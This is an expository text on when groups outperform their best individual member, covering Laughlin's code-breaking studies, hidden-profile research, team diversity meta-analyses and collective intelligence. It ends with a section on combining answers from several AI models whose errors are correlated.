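In Hong and Page's model, all solvers agree on the value of each answer and judge it without error, so when one finds a better answer, the others adopt it at once. In Laughlin's terms, every improvement is perfectly demonstrable. In politics, people often disagree about which outcomes are better. Even when they agree on the goal, they may not be able to tell which proposal comes closer to it.

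In the four-state example, suppose that a pair moves only if both members can find the same move on their own, a strict version of truth-supported wins. Solvers 1 and 2, who together found *d* from every starting point, never have a move in common, because solver 1 moves only from *a* and *c* and solver 2 only from *b*. They stay where they start and average 0.625, worse than either does alone. Solvers 1 and 3 both know how to get from *a* to *b*, so they average 0.6875. Under this rule the more similar pair does better, and solvers 1 and 2, who had the most to offer each other, do worst.

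## Whether the result holds in other laboratories and on other tasks

A group can use a member's better idea only if the others recognise it, which is much easier on some tasks than on others. Laughlin's groups may have beaten the best individuals because letters-to-numbers problems suit groups unusually well. Other researchers have since repeated the task and made similar comparisons on planning problems, noisy announcements, word puzzles and strategy games.

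### The same task with other students

Wiley and Jensen came closest to repeating the original experiment. They gave Laughlin's instructions to 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Thirty worked alone, 30 in pairs and 30 in groups of three, and everyone tried to find the same secret coding.

In Wiley and Jensen's experiment, groups of three needed 6.7 trials on average, while the best of three individuals needed 8.5. A gap that large would arise by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time. Pairs needed 8.87 trials, the same as the best of two individuals. Laughlin's larger experiment of the same year had the same pattern. Wiley and Jensen's ten-trial limit probably made the groups' lead look smaller than it was, because a person who would have needed 15 trials received a score of 11.

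The replication had only ten groups of three and used a single coding. No one appears to have run a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to a design and an analysis before collecting data. The evidence on this task therefore consists of Laughlin's own series and one small study from another laboratory.

Wiley and Jensen also counted how often solvers asked for something they had already learned. Sixty per cent of individuals did this at least once, compared with 53 per cent of pairs and 20 per cent of groups of three. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the error-catching that Laughlin proposed.

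The groups of three also proposed more informative equations. A perfect reasoner could have identified 1.64 letters per trial from their equations, compared with 1.18 from those of the best individuals and 1.14 from those of pairs. The groups of three did not use reliably longer equations than the others, whereas Laughlin's groups had used more complex ones.

After the main task, the students had three minutes to solve an algebra problem about two trains, and the researchers counted those who solved it as mathematically skilled. Pairs did better than people working alone only when both members were skilled, but groups of three did better even when only one member was.

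This may again be because a skilled member of a group of three needs to persuade only one of the other two. If each has an even chance of accepting a good idea, at least one will accept it three times in four, compared with half the time in a pair. But only four groups of three had a single skilled member, only one had none, and only two pairs had two skilled members. The researchers also sorted the groups by skill afterwards instead of assigning people to skilled and mixed groups, so the result is little more than a reason to run a larger experiment.

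### Two ways to pick the best individual

Wiley and Jensen, like Laughlin, picked the best individual after seeing the results. A researcher can instead pick the person who did best on an earlier test and compare the group with that person's performance on a new problem, and this can change the conclusion.

A person's result on one problem depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as an early guess that happens to be right. Whoever comes first among three people is likely to have had both. On the next problem the skill remains, but the luck is as likely to be bad as good. The expected lead of a person picked on an earlier problem is

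lead on the earlier problem × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between people's results on the two problems. If *r* is 1, the best person stays just as far ahead. If *r* is 0, the earlier result was all luck, and the chosen person will do no better than average.

Wiley and Jensen's figures show how much this can matter. The last column of the table uses an invented value of 0.5 for *r*, because their students solved only one problem.

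| Size | Real groups | Average individual | Best individual, picked afterwards | Best individual, picked on an earlier problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.87 | 9.67 | 8.87 | 9.27 |
| 3 | 6.70 | 9.67 | 8.50 | 9.09 |

Groups of three beat the best individual whether that person is picked afterwards or on an earlier problem. Pairs tie with a best individual picked afterwards, but would beat one picked on an earlier problem by 0.4 trials. A researcher could therefore use the same pairs to report that pairs show strong synergy or that they don't.

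Laughlin therefore used the harder standard, and his groups of three or more still met it. This makes his result more convincing than if he had picked the best people in advance. The harder standard is also fair, because a laboratory could set three people to work separately and stop when the first one finds the coding, which the experimenter's reply would prove correct. The laboratory would then benefit from whoever happened to be lucky. If nobody can tell which of three answers is best, the laboratory can't do this, and the realistic alternative is to pick a person by past results.

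### Assigning students to rooms

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study to pick its best individuals in advance. The researchers preregistered their design and main comparisons. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and the assignment had to obey rules, such as that two particular students may not share a room. An easy problem had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the problems by how long a computer program took to find the best assignment.

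First, 1,200 people solved five problems alone. The researchers then invited them back, and 828 took part in the second phase, most in groups of three that communicated by text chat and the rest alone. After excluding incomplete data, the researchers had 196 groups and 234 individuals. Each group or individual solved five new problems, ranging from very easy to very hard, with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

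The researchers formed each nominal group from three people who had worked alone. They compared the real groups with a random member of the nominal group, the member who had scored highest in the first phase, the fastest member and the most efficient member, measured by score divided by time taken.

The groups' final assignments were slightly better than the random member's, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and slightly worse than the highest scorer's, by about 0.08 (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). The shortfall against the highest scorer was only just statistically significant. The researchers had picked the highest scorers by their scores on earlier problems. The groups would probably have fallen further behind the best of three picked afterwards, which is a harder standard to beat.

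Groups were slower than the fastest individuals on easy problems but as fast on the hardest ones. On the hardest problems they were also more efficient than the most efficient of the chosen individuals, which Almaatouq and colleagues count as strong synergy.

Efficiency here is mostly a measure of speed, because nearly all scores were between 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum, while the average time rose from about two minutes on the easiest problems to six on the hardest. Suppose a group scores 86 in five minutes and an individual scores 88 in six. The group earns 17.2 points a minute and the individual 14.7, so the group is more efficient even though its answer is worse. But the group has three members, so it earns only 5.7 points a minute per person, and a manager who had already identified the best individual would need to pay only that person. Group members could also move different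 students at the same time, which may account for some of their speed.

The software recorded the time of every move, so the researchers could see where groups gained and lost time. Groups always made their first move sooner than individuals did. After finding their best assignment, they always spent longer than individuals did exploring alternatives and agreeing to stop. This extra time was about the same at every level of difficulty. The time groups saved on the way to their best assignment grew with difficulty, and it exceeded the extra time only on harder problems.

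Groups also tried more assignments and a wider variety of them. The best assignment they found was about as good as the highest scorer's, but they submitted something worse than their best about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the highest scorers. This is a process loss in Steiner's sense, since the group had already found the better answer. A button for returning to an earlier assignment might have removed part of the groups' disadvantage.

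Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that psychologists have mostly seen process losses because laboratory tasks are usually simple. Letters-to-numbers problems fit this idea, as they are harder than most laboratory tasks. But Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020) use a mathematical model in *When Groups Perform Better Than Teammates* to argue that difficulty has to be judged against the members' ability. In their model, having more intelligent members reduces a group's collective advantage on simple tasks and increases it on complex ones. The relationship changes direction on tasks of middling difficulty.

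The truth-wins formula gives a similar pattern for a group's lead over a single person. If 5 per cent of people can solve a problem alone, a group of four is 13.5 percentage points more likely to solve it than one person is. The lead is 46 points if 30 per cent of people can solve the problem, but only 10 if 90 per cent can. Carletti and colleagues did not test their model on people, and neither calculation compares a group with its best member. Still, both calculations suggest that people gain much from working together only when a problem is hard for them, though not hopeless.

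### Garbled announcements and survival rankings

Groups have beaten their own best member on a task much closer to everyday life than codes or room plans. Clément, Krause and colleagues (2013), in *Collective Cognition in Humans*, played noisy recordings of a train announcement and an airport announcement to 167 students in Bielefeld, Germany, in 21 groups, nearly all of eight. After each recording, everyone had one minute to write down what they had heard. They then had four more minutes to work alone on one announcement, and four minutes to agree on a version of the other with their group.

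The researchers measured errors by counting how many words they would have to insert, delete or replace to restore the original, and dividing by its length. Before the discussion, the best member of each group had an average error rate of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for the groups' joint versions. The joint versions also conveyed more of the important facts, such as the platform or the flight number.

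The best members had worked for only one minute, and the groups had four more. When students spent those extra minutes alone, the best individual's error rate fell from 0.41 to 0.37. The researchers could not distinguish this drop from chance, but it is half the size of the groups' improvement. They couldn't compare the two conditions directly, because students who worked alone in the first round did worse than those who worked alone in the second, and the two announcements gave different results. On the measure of important facts, the best individuals didn't improve with extra time, so the case for a benefit from discussion is stronger there.

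The groups still left much of their members' knowledge unused. When Clément and colleagues took the best answer for each word from the members' first attempts, the combined versions had an error rate of only 0.16. The groups therefore beat their best member but fell well short of the truth-wins level, as the teams in class tests did. For most words, the groups chose what all or most of the members who had written something had already put down. Only 6 of the 375 words the researchers classified were new to the whole group.

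Members' partial knowledge is harder to combine into a joint ranking. In the plane-crash exercise that Meslec and colleagues ran in Romania, groups did worse than their best member. Their second study, in the Netherlands, used a moon-crash exercise with 15 items to rank. A student can explain that matches won't burn without oxygen, but can't easily prove that one useful item belongs fourth and another sixth.

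The researchers wanted to know whether instructions would help, and in the second study they compared four conditions:

| How the group decided | Groups | Average lead over its best member |
|---|---|---|
| However it liked | 21 | −2.47 |
| By its own rule, with the aim of beating its best member | 21 | −1.36 |
| By agreeing on every item | 18 | 1.38 |
| By its own rule, after reading how ants find and build on the most successful forager | 19 | 3.05 |

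Meslec and colleagues conclude that the groups that had read about ants reached strong synergy. These groups did significantly better than the groups in the first two rows, but their leads over their best members varied so much that the average of 3.05 is less than one and a half standard errors above zero, and chance could easily produce it. In the Romanian study, groups given the same ant story did worse than their best members, by 3.69 points on average.

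The ranking studies also make the best member hard to beat, because the same score from before the discussion identifies the best member and is the score the group has to beat. Any luck in that score therefore counts against the group. In the second study, groups whose best member had scored higher tended to have a smaller lead over that member (a correlation of −0.4). Luck would produce this pattern, but a very good best member also leaves the group less room to improve.

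### Answers that are hard to check

Laughlin and Ellis's theory predicts that groups will struggle if members can't recognise a correct answer. Amir, Amir and colleagues tested this in *The more the merrier* (2018) with two kinds of problem that were about equally hard to solve, though one was harder to check than the other.

In one problem, the solver has to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it. In the other, two players take turns moving through a network without revisiting a point, and a player who has nowhere left to go loses. The solver has to name a first move that guarantees a win. To check that move, a person has to consider every possible reply, every answer to each reply, and so on.

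The researchers recruited 296 people online and gave each person one type of problem, in an easy or a hard version. Each person then saw a correct solution, a wrong one and their own, and accepted or rejected each. Fewer than one in five people solved the hard versions. The table shows the judgments of those who failed to find the solution.

| Judgment by people who had not solved the problem | Route problem | Game problem |
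|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct solution | 88% | 36% |
| Rejected the wrong solution | 94% | 45% |

These participants never talked to one another, so the researchers used the percentages to simulate groups. A simulated group succeeded if at least one member had solved the problem, a majority accepted the correct solution and a majority rejected the wrong one. Larger groups always did better on the route problem, but on the game problem performance peaked at 12 members and then declined.

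A short calculation explains the decline. Suppose that 17 per cent of people solve the game problem and always recognise the right answer, while the others accept it 36 per cent of the time. The probability that a randomly chosen person accepts it is then 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.36, or 0.47. Since this is below one half, a majority for the correct answer becomes less likely as the group grows. A majority accepts it 45 per cent of the time in a group of three, but only about a quarter of the time in a group of 101. Adding people makes it more likely that someone has the answer, but in a large group this is already nearly certain, so each further member mostly adds a vote that is slightly more likely to be against the answer than for it.

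Amir and colleagues confirmed that people recognise answers more easily on some problems than on others, even when the problems are equally hard to solve. Their results about group size are a less reliable guide to real groups, because a person who had found the winning move could take the others through the replies one by one and might change some of their minds.

### Twenty tasks compared

Most researchers have tested groups on one task or a handful. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals*, Xinlan Emily Hu gives this as a reason why their conclusions conflict. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) ran a single experiment with 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone (193 people), in groups of three (134 groups) or in groups of six (106 groups). They compared each group's score with the scores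 of the same number of people working alone on the same version of the task.

Groups outperformed a random individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but outperformed the best individual on only five. They beat the best individual in 26 per cent of the 120 combinations of task, difficulty and group size. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better.

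Groups did not outperform the best individual on some tasks, including room assignment. The groups' lead over a random individual grew as the room problems became harder, as Almaatouq and colleagues had found, but it shrank as a Whac-a-Mole game became harder.

Hu and colleagues had 121 online workers rate tasks on features such as whether the answer can be proved correct, and used the ratings to predict how well groups would do. They fitted a model to 15 tasks and tested it on the other five. Whether the answer could be proved correct was the most useful predictor, as Laughlin's theory would suggest, followed by the need for creative ideas. Uncertainty about whether a solution would work was associated with worse group performance.

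Two of the creative tasks show how these features interact. Groups beat the best individual at making words from letters, where anyone can see whether a word is valid, but not at writing advertisements, where members could argue about which slogan was more appealing.

These predictions are better than those based on traditional task types, but still rough. In *The Task Space*, a score of 1 means that the group did as well as the best individual. The model's typical error on the new tasks was 0.28, so it could easily predict a tie when groups do 20 per cent better or worse. The researchers also didn't vary the features one at a time, and tasks with provable answers may differ from the others in ways that nobody rated.

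Some of the groups' successes come from adding up what members produce. When the task was to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups had about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people who each matched the best individual, with no overlap between their lists, would have had three times as many. People working separately might have produced more than the groups, as they did in the 1958 brainstorming experiment. In a letters-to-numbers problem, by contrast, nobody can combine separate solutions afterwards.

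Groups have shown strong synergy in the number of trials they need to break a code, the accuracy of a reconstructed announcement, the number of valid words they construct and, on hard room problems, the points they earn per minute. The first three tasks have many small parts, and members can often tell whether a part is right. Groups have not reliably beaten the best individual on the quality of a single room plan or survival ranking. Being able to divide the work is not enough, however, since Hu and colleagues' groups did not outperform the best individual at typing.

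## Which differences between members help real groups

Hu and colleagues asked which tasks suit groups, but someone putting a team together usually already has the task and has to decide who should work on it. Candidates may differ in knowledge, in skills or ways of tackling a problem, and in demographic background, such as age, sex or nationality. Arguments about diversity often confuse these differences, as when people cite Hong and Page's model to defend demographic diversity. Researchers have studied each kind in real groups, with different results.

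### Facts that only one member knows

A group whose members know different things should be able to make a better decision than any of them could alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used a small example to show why this is hard. Three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts for B, but they have only one of the facts for A in common.

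| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | seven | four |

Each member knows four facts favoring B and three favoring A, but the group's combined facts favor A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. Neither following the best member nor voting would help, because everyone starts out wrong. A group that chose A would therefore achieve an assembly bonus.

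Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and each candidate had four bad points. In some groups, every student read the complete descriptions. In others, each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, and all of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. In a third set of groups, half the members read descriptions that favoured B and half read descriptions that favoured C. In every group, the members together had all the information.

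| What the members read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Different parts, all favouring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Different parts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion strengthened the views members brought to it. Only seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose candidate A, and each of those seven happened to include at least two people who had preferred A beforehand. Stasser and Titus had warned members that others might have different information. They had also expected groups split between B and C to discuss the candidates more thoroughly, but those groups did no better.

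### Why groups dwell on what everyone knows

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it, because any of them can mention it. Suppose that each member of the group of three independently mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, while a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3.

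On average, the group will hear 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 facts for B and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 facts for A. The discussion slightly favours B, although the full list favours A by seven to four. In this example, the discussion favours A only if members mention more than about 38 per cent of what they know.

The imbalance between shared and unshared facts grows as groups get larger. In a group of eight, a fact that everyone knows comes up 94 per cent of the time, while a fact that only one person knows still comes up 30 per cent of the time. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reviews earlier work that fits this pattern. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of the time on shared facts, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

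The arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because a member who kept a fair count of everything they had read or heard would end the discussion with an average of 4.2 facts for A and four for B, so quite a few members should change their minds. Stasser and Titus thought that people also tend to remember and argue for points that support their existing choice. After the discussions, members of the groups with divided information recalled more of the winner's good points than before, but no more of the bad ones. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that people fail to allow for repetition, so a fact that three members mention can seem weightier than a fact mentioned once.

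People often get a hidden profile wrong even when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Hardly anyone found the best candidate. These participants worked alone, so poor discussion can't be the reason. They had already formed a preference, and it influenced how they judged the new facts. In *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) cite a later estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if they exchanged everything.

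*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which the researchers used payments to give all members the same goal, so nobody had a reason to withhold information. Most groups still chose the worse option.

The largest summary of this research, a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when its merits were hidden than when every member had all the information. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, they were about four and a half times less likely.

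According to Nicholson and colleagues, Lu and colleagues measured pooling in two ways. The proportion of the unshared facts that a group mentioned correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, which is large for social psychology. The share of discussion spent on unshared facts correlated at 0.25. A plausible reason for the difference is that a group can do well on the second measure by discussing one unshared fact at length.

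These correlations don't prove that pooling improves decisions, since careful groups might both share more and reason better. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) offers some support for a more specific link, between decision quality and discussion of facts that only some members had. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about facts that everyone had, but only the amount they discussed of the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

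### Diversity in teams at work

A hidden-profile experiment guarantees that the members' differences matter, because the researcher divides the information needed for the answer among them. In an ordinary workplace, nobody knows beforehand whether an accountant and an engineer, or a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, hold different pieces of the answer. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, about four times as many reports as a well-known 2012 meta-analysis by van Dijk and colleagues. Its search covered 13 languages, and about a fifth of the studies came from China.

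The table gives the average correlation between each kind of diversity and team performance. The range shows where Wallrich and colleagues expect the true correlation to lie in 80 per cent of settings. The last column converts the average into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly picked teams performs better, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. This chance would be 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

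| Kind of diversity | What researchers mostly measured | Average correlation | Range | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | gender, age | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | level of education, degree subject | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | time in the organisation, job function | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 | 51.3% |

All three averages are reliably above zero but too small to be of much use. Even the largest accounts for less than a fifth of one per cent of the variation in performance between teams (0.042² = 0.0018). Wallrich and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.1 was the smallest correlation worth caring about, and all three were clearly below it. They concluded that a general increase in performance is not the strongest argument for diversity programmes, and that moral and legal arguments don't depend on it.

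Results vary a lot around these averages. For job-related diversity, the range in the table means that the more diverse of two teams might do better 45 per cent of the time in one setting and 57 per cent in another. Studies of US federal agencies have linked ethnic diversity to both better and worse performance. An average near zero could mean that diversity rarely matters, or that it helps some teams and harms others.

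Members who differ may have more ideas between them, but they may also divide into "us" and "them" (social categorisation) and talk less freely. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of 38,304 teams that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation.

The pattern across kinds of diversity partly fits this account. Differences in degree subject, job function and nationality had small positive links with performance, while differences in age, ethnicity, values and level of education had no reliable link. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that the first three bring in distinct knowledge, while the other four are more a matter of social identity. They admit that gender, which also had a small positive link, doesn't fit well.

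The kind of work also mattered. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams, and the figures were almost the same for results that called for creativity. On complex tasks, cognitive and job-related diversity had more positive links with performance, but demographic diversity did not. People who expect diversity to help would predict differences in this direction, but every one of these averages was below 0.1. None of the conditions Wallrich and colleagues had planned to test explained as much as 5 per cent of the variation between results. Favourable conditions for diversity probably exist, but the studies recorded too little about how teams worked to identify them. For example, very few reported whether members felt safe speaking up.

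Another possibility is that moderate diversity is best. If performance rises as diversity increases from none to a middling level and then falls again, the rise and the fall can cancel out and leave a correlation of zero. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for a curve of any kind, and just one properly checked whether performance turned downwards.

These studies also don't show what happens when someone changes the make-up of a team. Nearly all of them are correlational, so any link between variety and success may arise because successful firms find it easier to recruit widely. They are also weak evidence for or against Hong and Page's idea, because a difference in educational level is a poor measure of whether two people search for answers in different ways. But they are evidence against the belief that a more varied team can be expected to perform noticeably better whatever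 its task.

### Able members and able groups

Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that teams should simply recruit the most able people, even though differences between members help little on average. Their paper, *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), reports two studies in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on a variety of tasks. In the second, 152 groups worked on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

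Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Psychologists find the same among individuals and summarise it with a single factor, general intelligence or *g*. Woolley and colleagues called the group version *c*, for collective intelligence. It accounted for 43 to 44 per cent of the differences in groups' scores. For example, if there were five tasks and every pair had a correlation of 0.3, one factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5, or 44 per cent, of the differences. If the tasks were unrelated, it would account for 20 per cent.

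Neither the members' average score on an intelligence test nor the highest score in the group strongly predicted *c*. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* gives the correlation with the average score as 0.15, which would account for about 2 per cent of the differences between groups. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, if they shared speaking turns more evenly, and if they included more women. The link with women disappeared once the researchers allowed for skill at reading emotions.

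None of this shows that diversity helps, since a group made up entirely of women would have no gender diversity. A high *c* also doesn't mean that a group beats its best member, because the factor only ranks groups against one another. But if Woolley and colleagues are right, a manager who hires by individual test scores will learn little about how the team will perform.

Critics have disputed both the factor and its independence from members' ability. Credé and Howardson reanalysed published data in 2017 and argued that one factor explains little of the differences between groups on many tasks, and that scores could be correlated partly because some groups made little effort on any of them. Bates and Gupta ran their own studies the same year and found that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ, according to *High-performing teams*, a later test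 of the factor.

That is far from 2 per cent, and imprecise tests are not enough to explain the gap. Random error in two measures multiplies the correlation between them by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no error. If members' intelligence really accounted for 80 per cent of the differences, the true correlation would be about 0.89. To reduce it to 0.15, both measures would need a reliability of about 0.17, which is lower than any psychologist would knowingly accept in a test. The two teams' results seem to genuinely conflict.

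Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded to the doubts in 2021 by pooling 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014) had already found that one factor accounted for 49 per cent of the differences among groups that met in person and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text.

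Support for the factor comes largely from one network of researchers. *g versus c*, a comparison of two meta-analyses, covered 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Woolley's network reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Differences in tasks or procedure might explain this, since most of the groups did at least some of the work online and the tests varied. Even so, the independent results are a good reason not to dismiss the importance of members' ability because of the 2010 paper.

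### Recognising the best member

A group benefits from an outstanding member only if it follows that person's advice at the right moments. In 2002 Bonner, Baumann and Dalal studied this with Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden row of colours from feedback on their guesses. Groups of three gave extra weight to their strongest player's proposals and performed about as well as the best of three people playing alone. So groups can recognise and use expertise, at least in a game where each guess gets clear feedback. But a group that only followed its best player would do equally well, so the result is not evidence of strong synergy.

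Recognition is harder when members can rely only on one another's confidence. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes pairs who made joint judgments about things they had seen. The pairs did better than the better partner alone when the two were about equally good, but worse when one was much worse than the other.

In a simple model of how this can happen, each person's sensitivity is the strength of the signal they receive divided by the size of their random errors. If two partners add their confidence as though both were equally reliable, the pair's sensitivity is the sum of their individual sensitivities divided by √2. If they know how good each of them is and weight their confidence accordingly, it is the square root of the sum of the squared individual sensitivities. The stronger partner's sensitivity is 1 in the table.

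| Weaker partner | Pair that trusts both equally | Pair that knows who is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

If the weaker partner's ability is less than about 0.41 of the stronger partner's, a pair that trusts both equally does worse than the stronger partner alone. A pair that knows who is better always gains something, however weak the second partner is. Unequal ability is therefore a problem only when members can't see the difference or are too polite to act on it. Wiley and Jensen's groups of three did well with only one mathematically skilled member.

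### Getting the differences used

Differences between members help a group only if they are relevant to its task. Researchers design hidden-profile experiments so that the differences are relevant, but team members in Wallrich and colleagues' studies often differed in ways that had no obvious connection with their work, which is probably one reason the correlations are so small.

The members also have to disclose what they know. Nicholson and colleagues describe several ways to encourage this. In one experiment, groups that exchanged facts about the options before saying which they preferred solved a hidden profile 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for groups that started with their preferences. In another, people working alone solved it 61 per cent of the time when they weren't told the others' preferences and 28 per cent when they were. Groups also shared more information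 and decided better when members knew who had which information, when they had to rank all the options instead of naming a favourite, and when a minority disagreed. Nicholson and colleagues themselves had some success asking groups to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and to explain why.

But sharing information isn't enough if members can't tell, or won't accept, that an answer is better than their own. Greitemeyer and colleagues told the members of three-person groups to each argue for a different candidate. These groups brought out more unshared facts than groups that talked freely, but their decisions were no better. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore distinguish discussing information from processing it. A group has to do both thoroughly and without favouring its initial choice.

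Because each step depends on the one before, a weakness in any of them limits the rest. In an invented example, some member has the decisive fact in 80 per cent of groups, that member mentions it half the time, and the others then change their minds half the time, so only 20 per cent of groups benefit. Making the membership more varied, so that someone always has the fact, would raise this to 25 per cent. Getting the fact mentioned every time would instead raise it to 40 per cent, and would require only a change in how the meeting starts.

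The later steps are easy in letters-to-numbers problems because members can check each other's deductions. Everyone also sees the same equations and answers, so nobody can accidentally withhold evidence.

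## Combining the separate answers of several AI models

People in a group have to talk before they can use what the others know. A program can put the same question to several AI models, or to one model several times, and combine the answers without any discussion. Machine-learning researchers call such a set of models an ensemble. It resembles a nominal group, except that someone has chosen a rule beforehand for combining the answers, such as averaging them, taking a vote or having a judge pick the best.

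The models never interact, so they cannot correct each other's reasoning as members of Laughlin's groups could. An ensemble can gain only when its members' errors cancel or when one member is right where another is wrong.

### When an average beats its members

In 1995 Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published an identity about averaging the outputs of neural networks. Page later called it the diversity prediction theorem. It applies to any set of estimates of a quantity:

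squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the mean squared distance between the members' estimates and their average. The table shows the calculation for two sets of three estimates, where the true value is 15.

| | Estimates 10, 13 and 19 | Estimates 10, 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 14 | 13 |
| Members' squared errors | 25, 4 and 16 | 25, 1 and 0 |
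| Mean squared error | 15 | 8.67 |
| Spread | 14 | 4.67 |
| Squared error of the average | 1 | 4 |
| Squared error of the best member | 4 | 0 |

The spread is never negative, so the average's squared error can't exceed the members' mean squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. Averaging therefore guarantees weak synergy in those cases, but not strong synergy. In the first set, some estimates are too low and one is too high, so the errors partly cancel. In the second set, no estimate is too high, so the average cannot be closer to the truth than the best member.

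By this identity, more disagreement makes the average more accurate only if the spread increases by more than the members' mean squared error. If the third estimate in the first set were 25 instead of 19, the spread would triple, from 14 to 42, but the mean squared error would rise just as much, from 15 to 43. The average would be 16, still one away from the truth.

### How many independent members a team is worth

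Averaging many estimates works best when the members' errors are independent. Let *v* be the variance of each member's error, and *r* the correlation between any two members' errors. Squaring the sum of *N* errors gives *N* terms that average *v*, and *N*(*N* − 1) cross-terms that average *rv*. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

*v* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

For independent members it would be *v*/*N*. A team with correlated errors is therefore worth only this many independent members:

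effective team size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

However large the team, this can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | Effective size of 5 members | Effective size of 30 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every member tends to guess ten units too high, the average of a thousand members will also be ten units too high.

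Correlated errors can also make it better to leave out a strong model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models' errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models. A less accurate model can be a better choice than a more accurate one only if it tends to be right where the others are wrong.

### How often different models err together

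AI models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

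Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement beyond what random picking would produce comes from the questions rather than the models. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and that more accurate models agreed more even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection.

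Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. On two similar tests, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

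Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers to unclear questions. But a simulation that accounted for this disagreement still predicted that nine independent models would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

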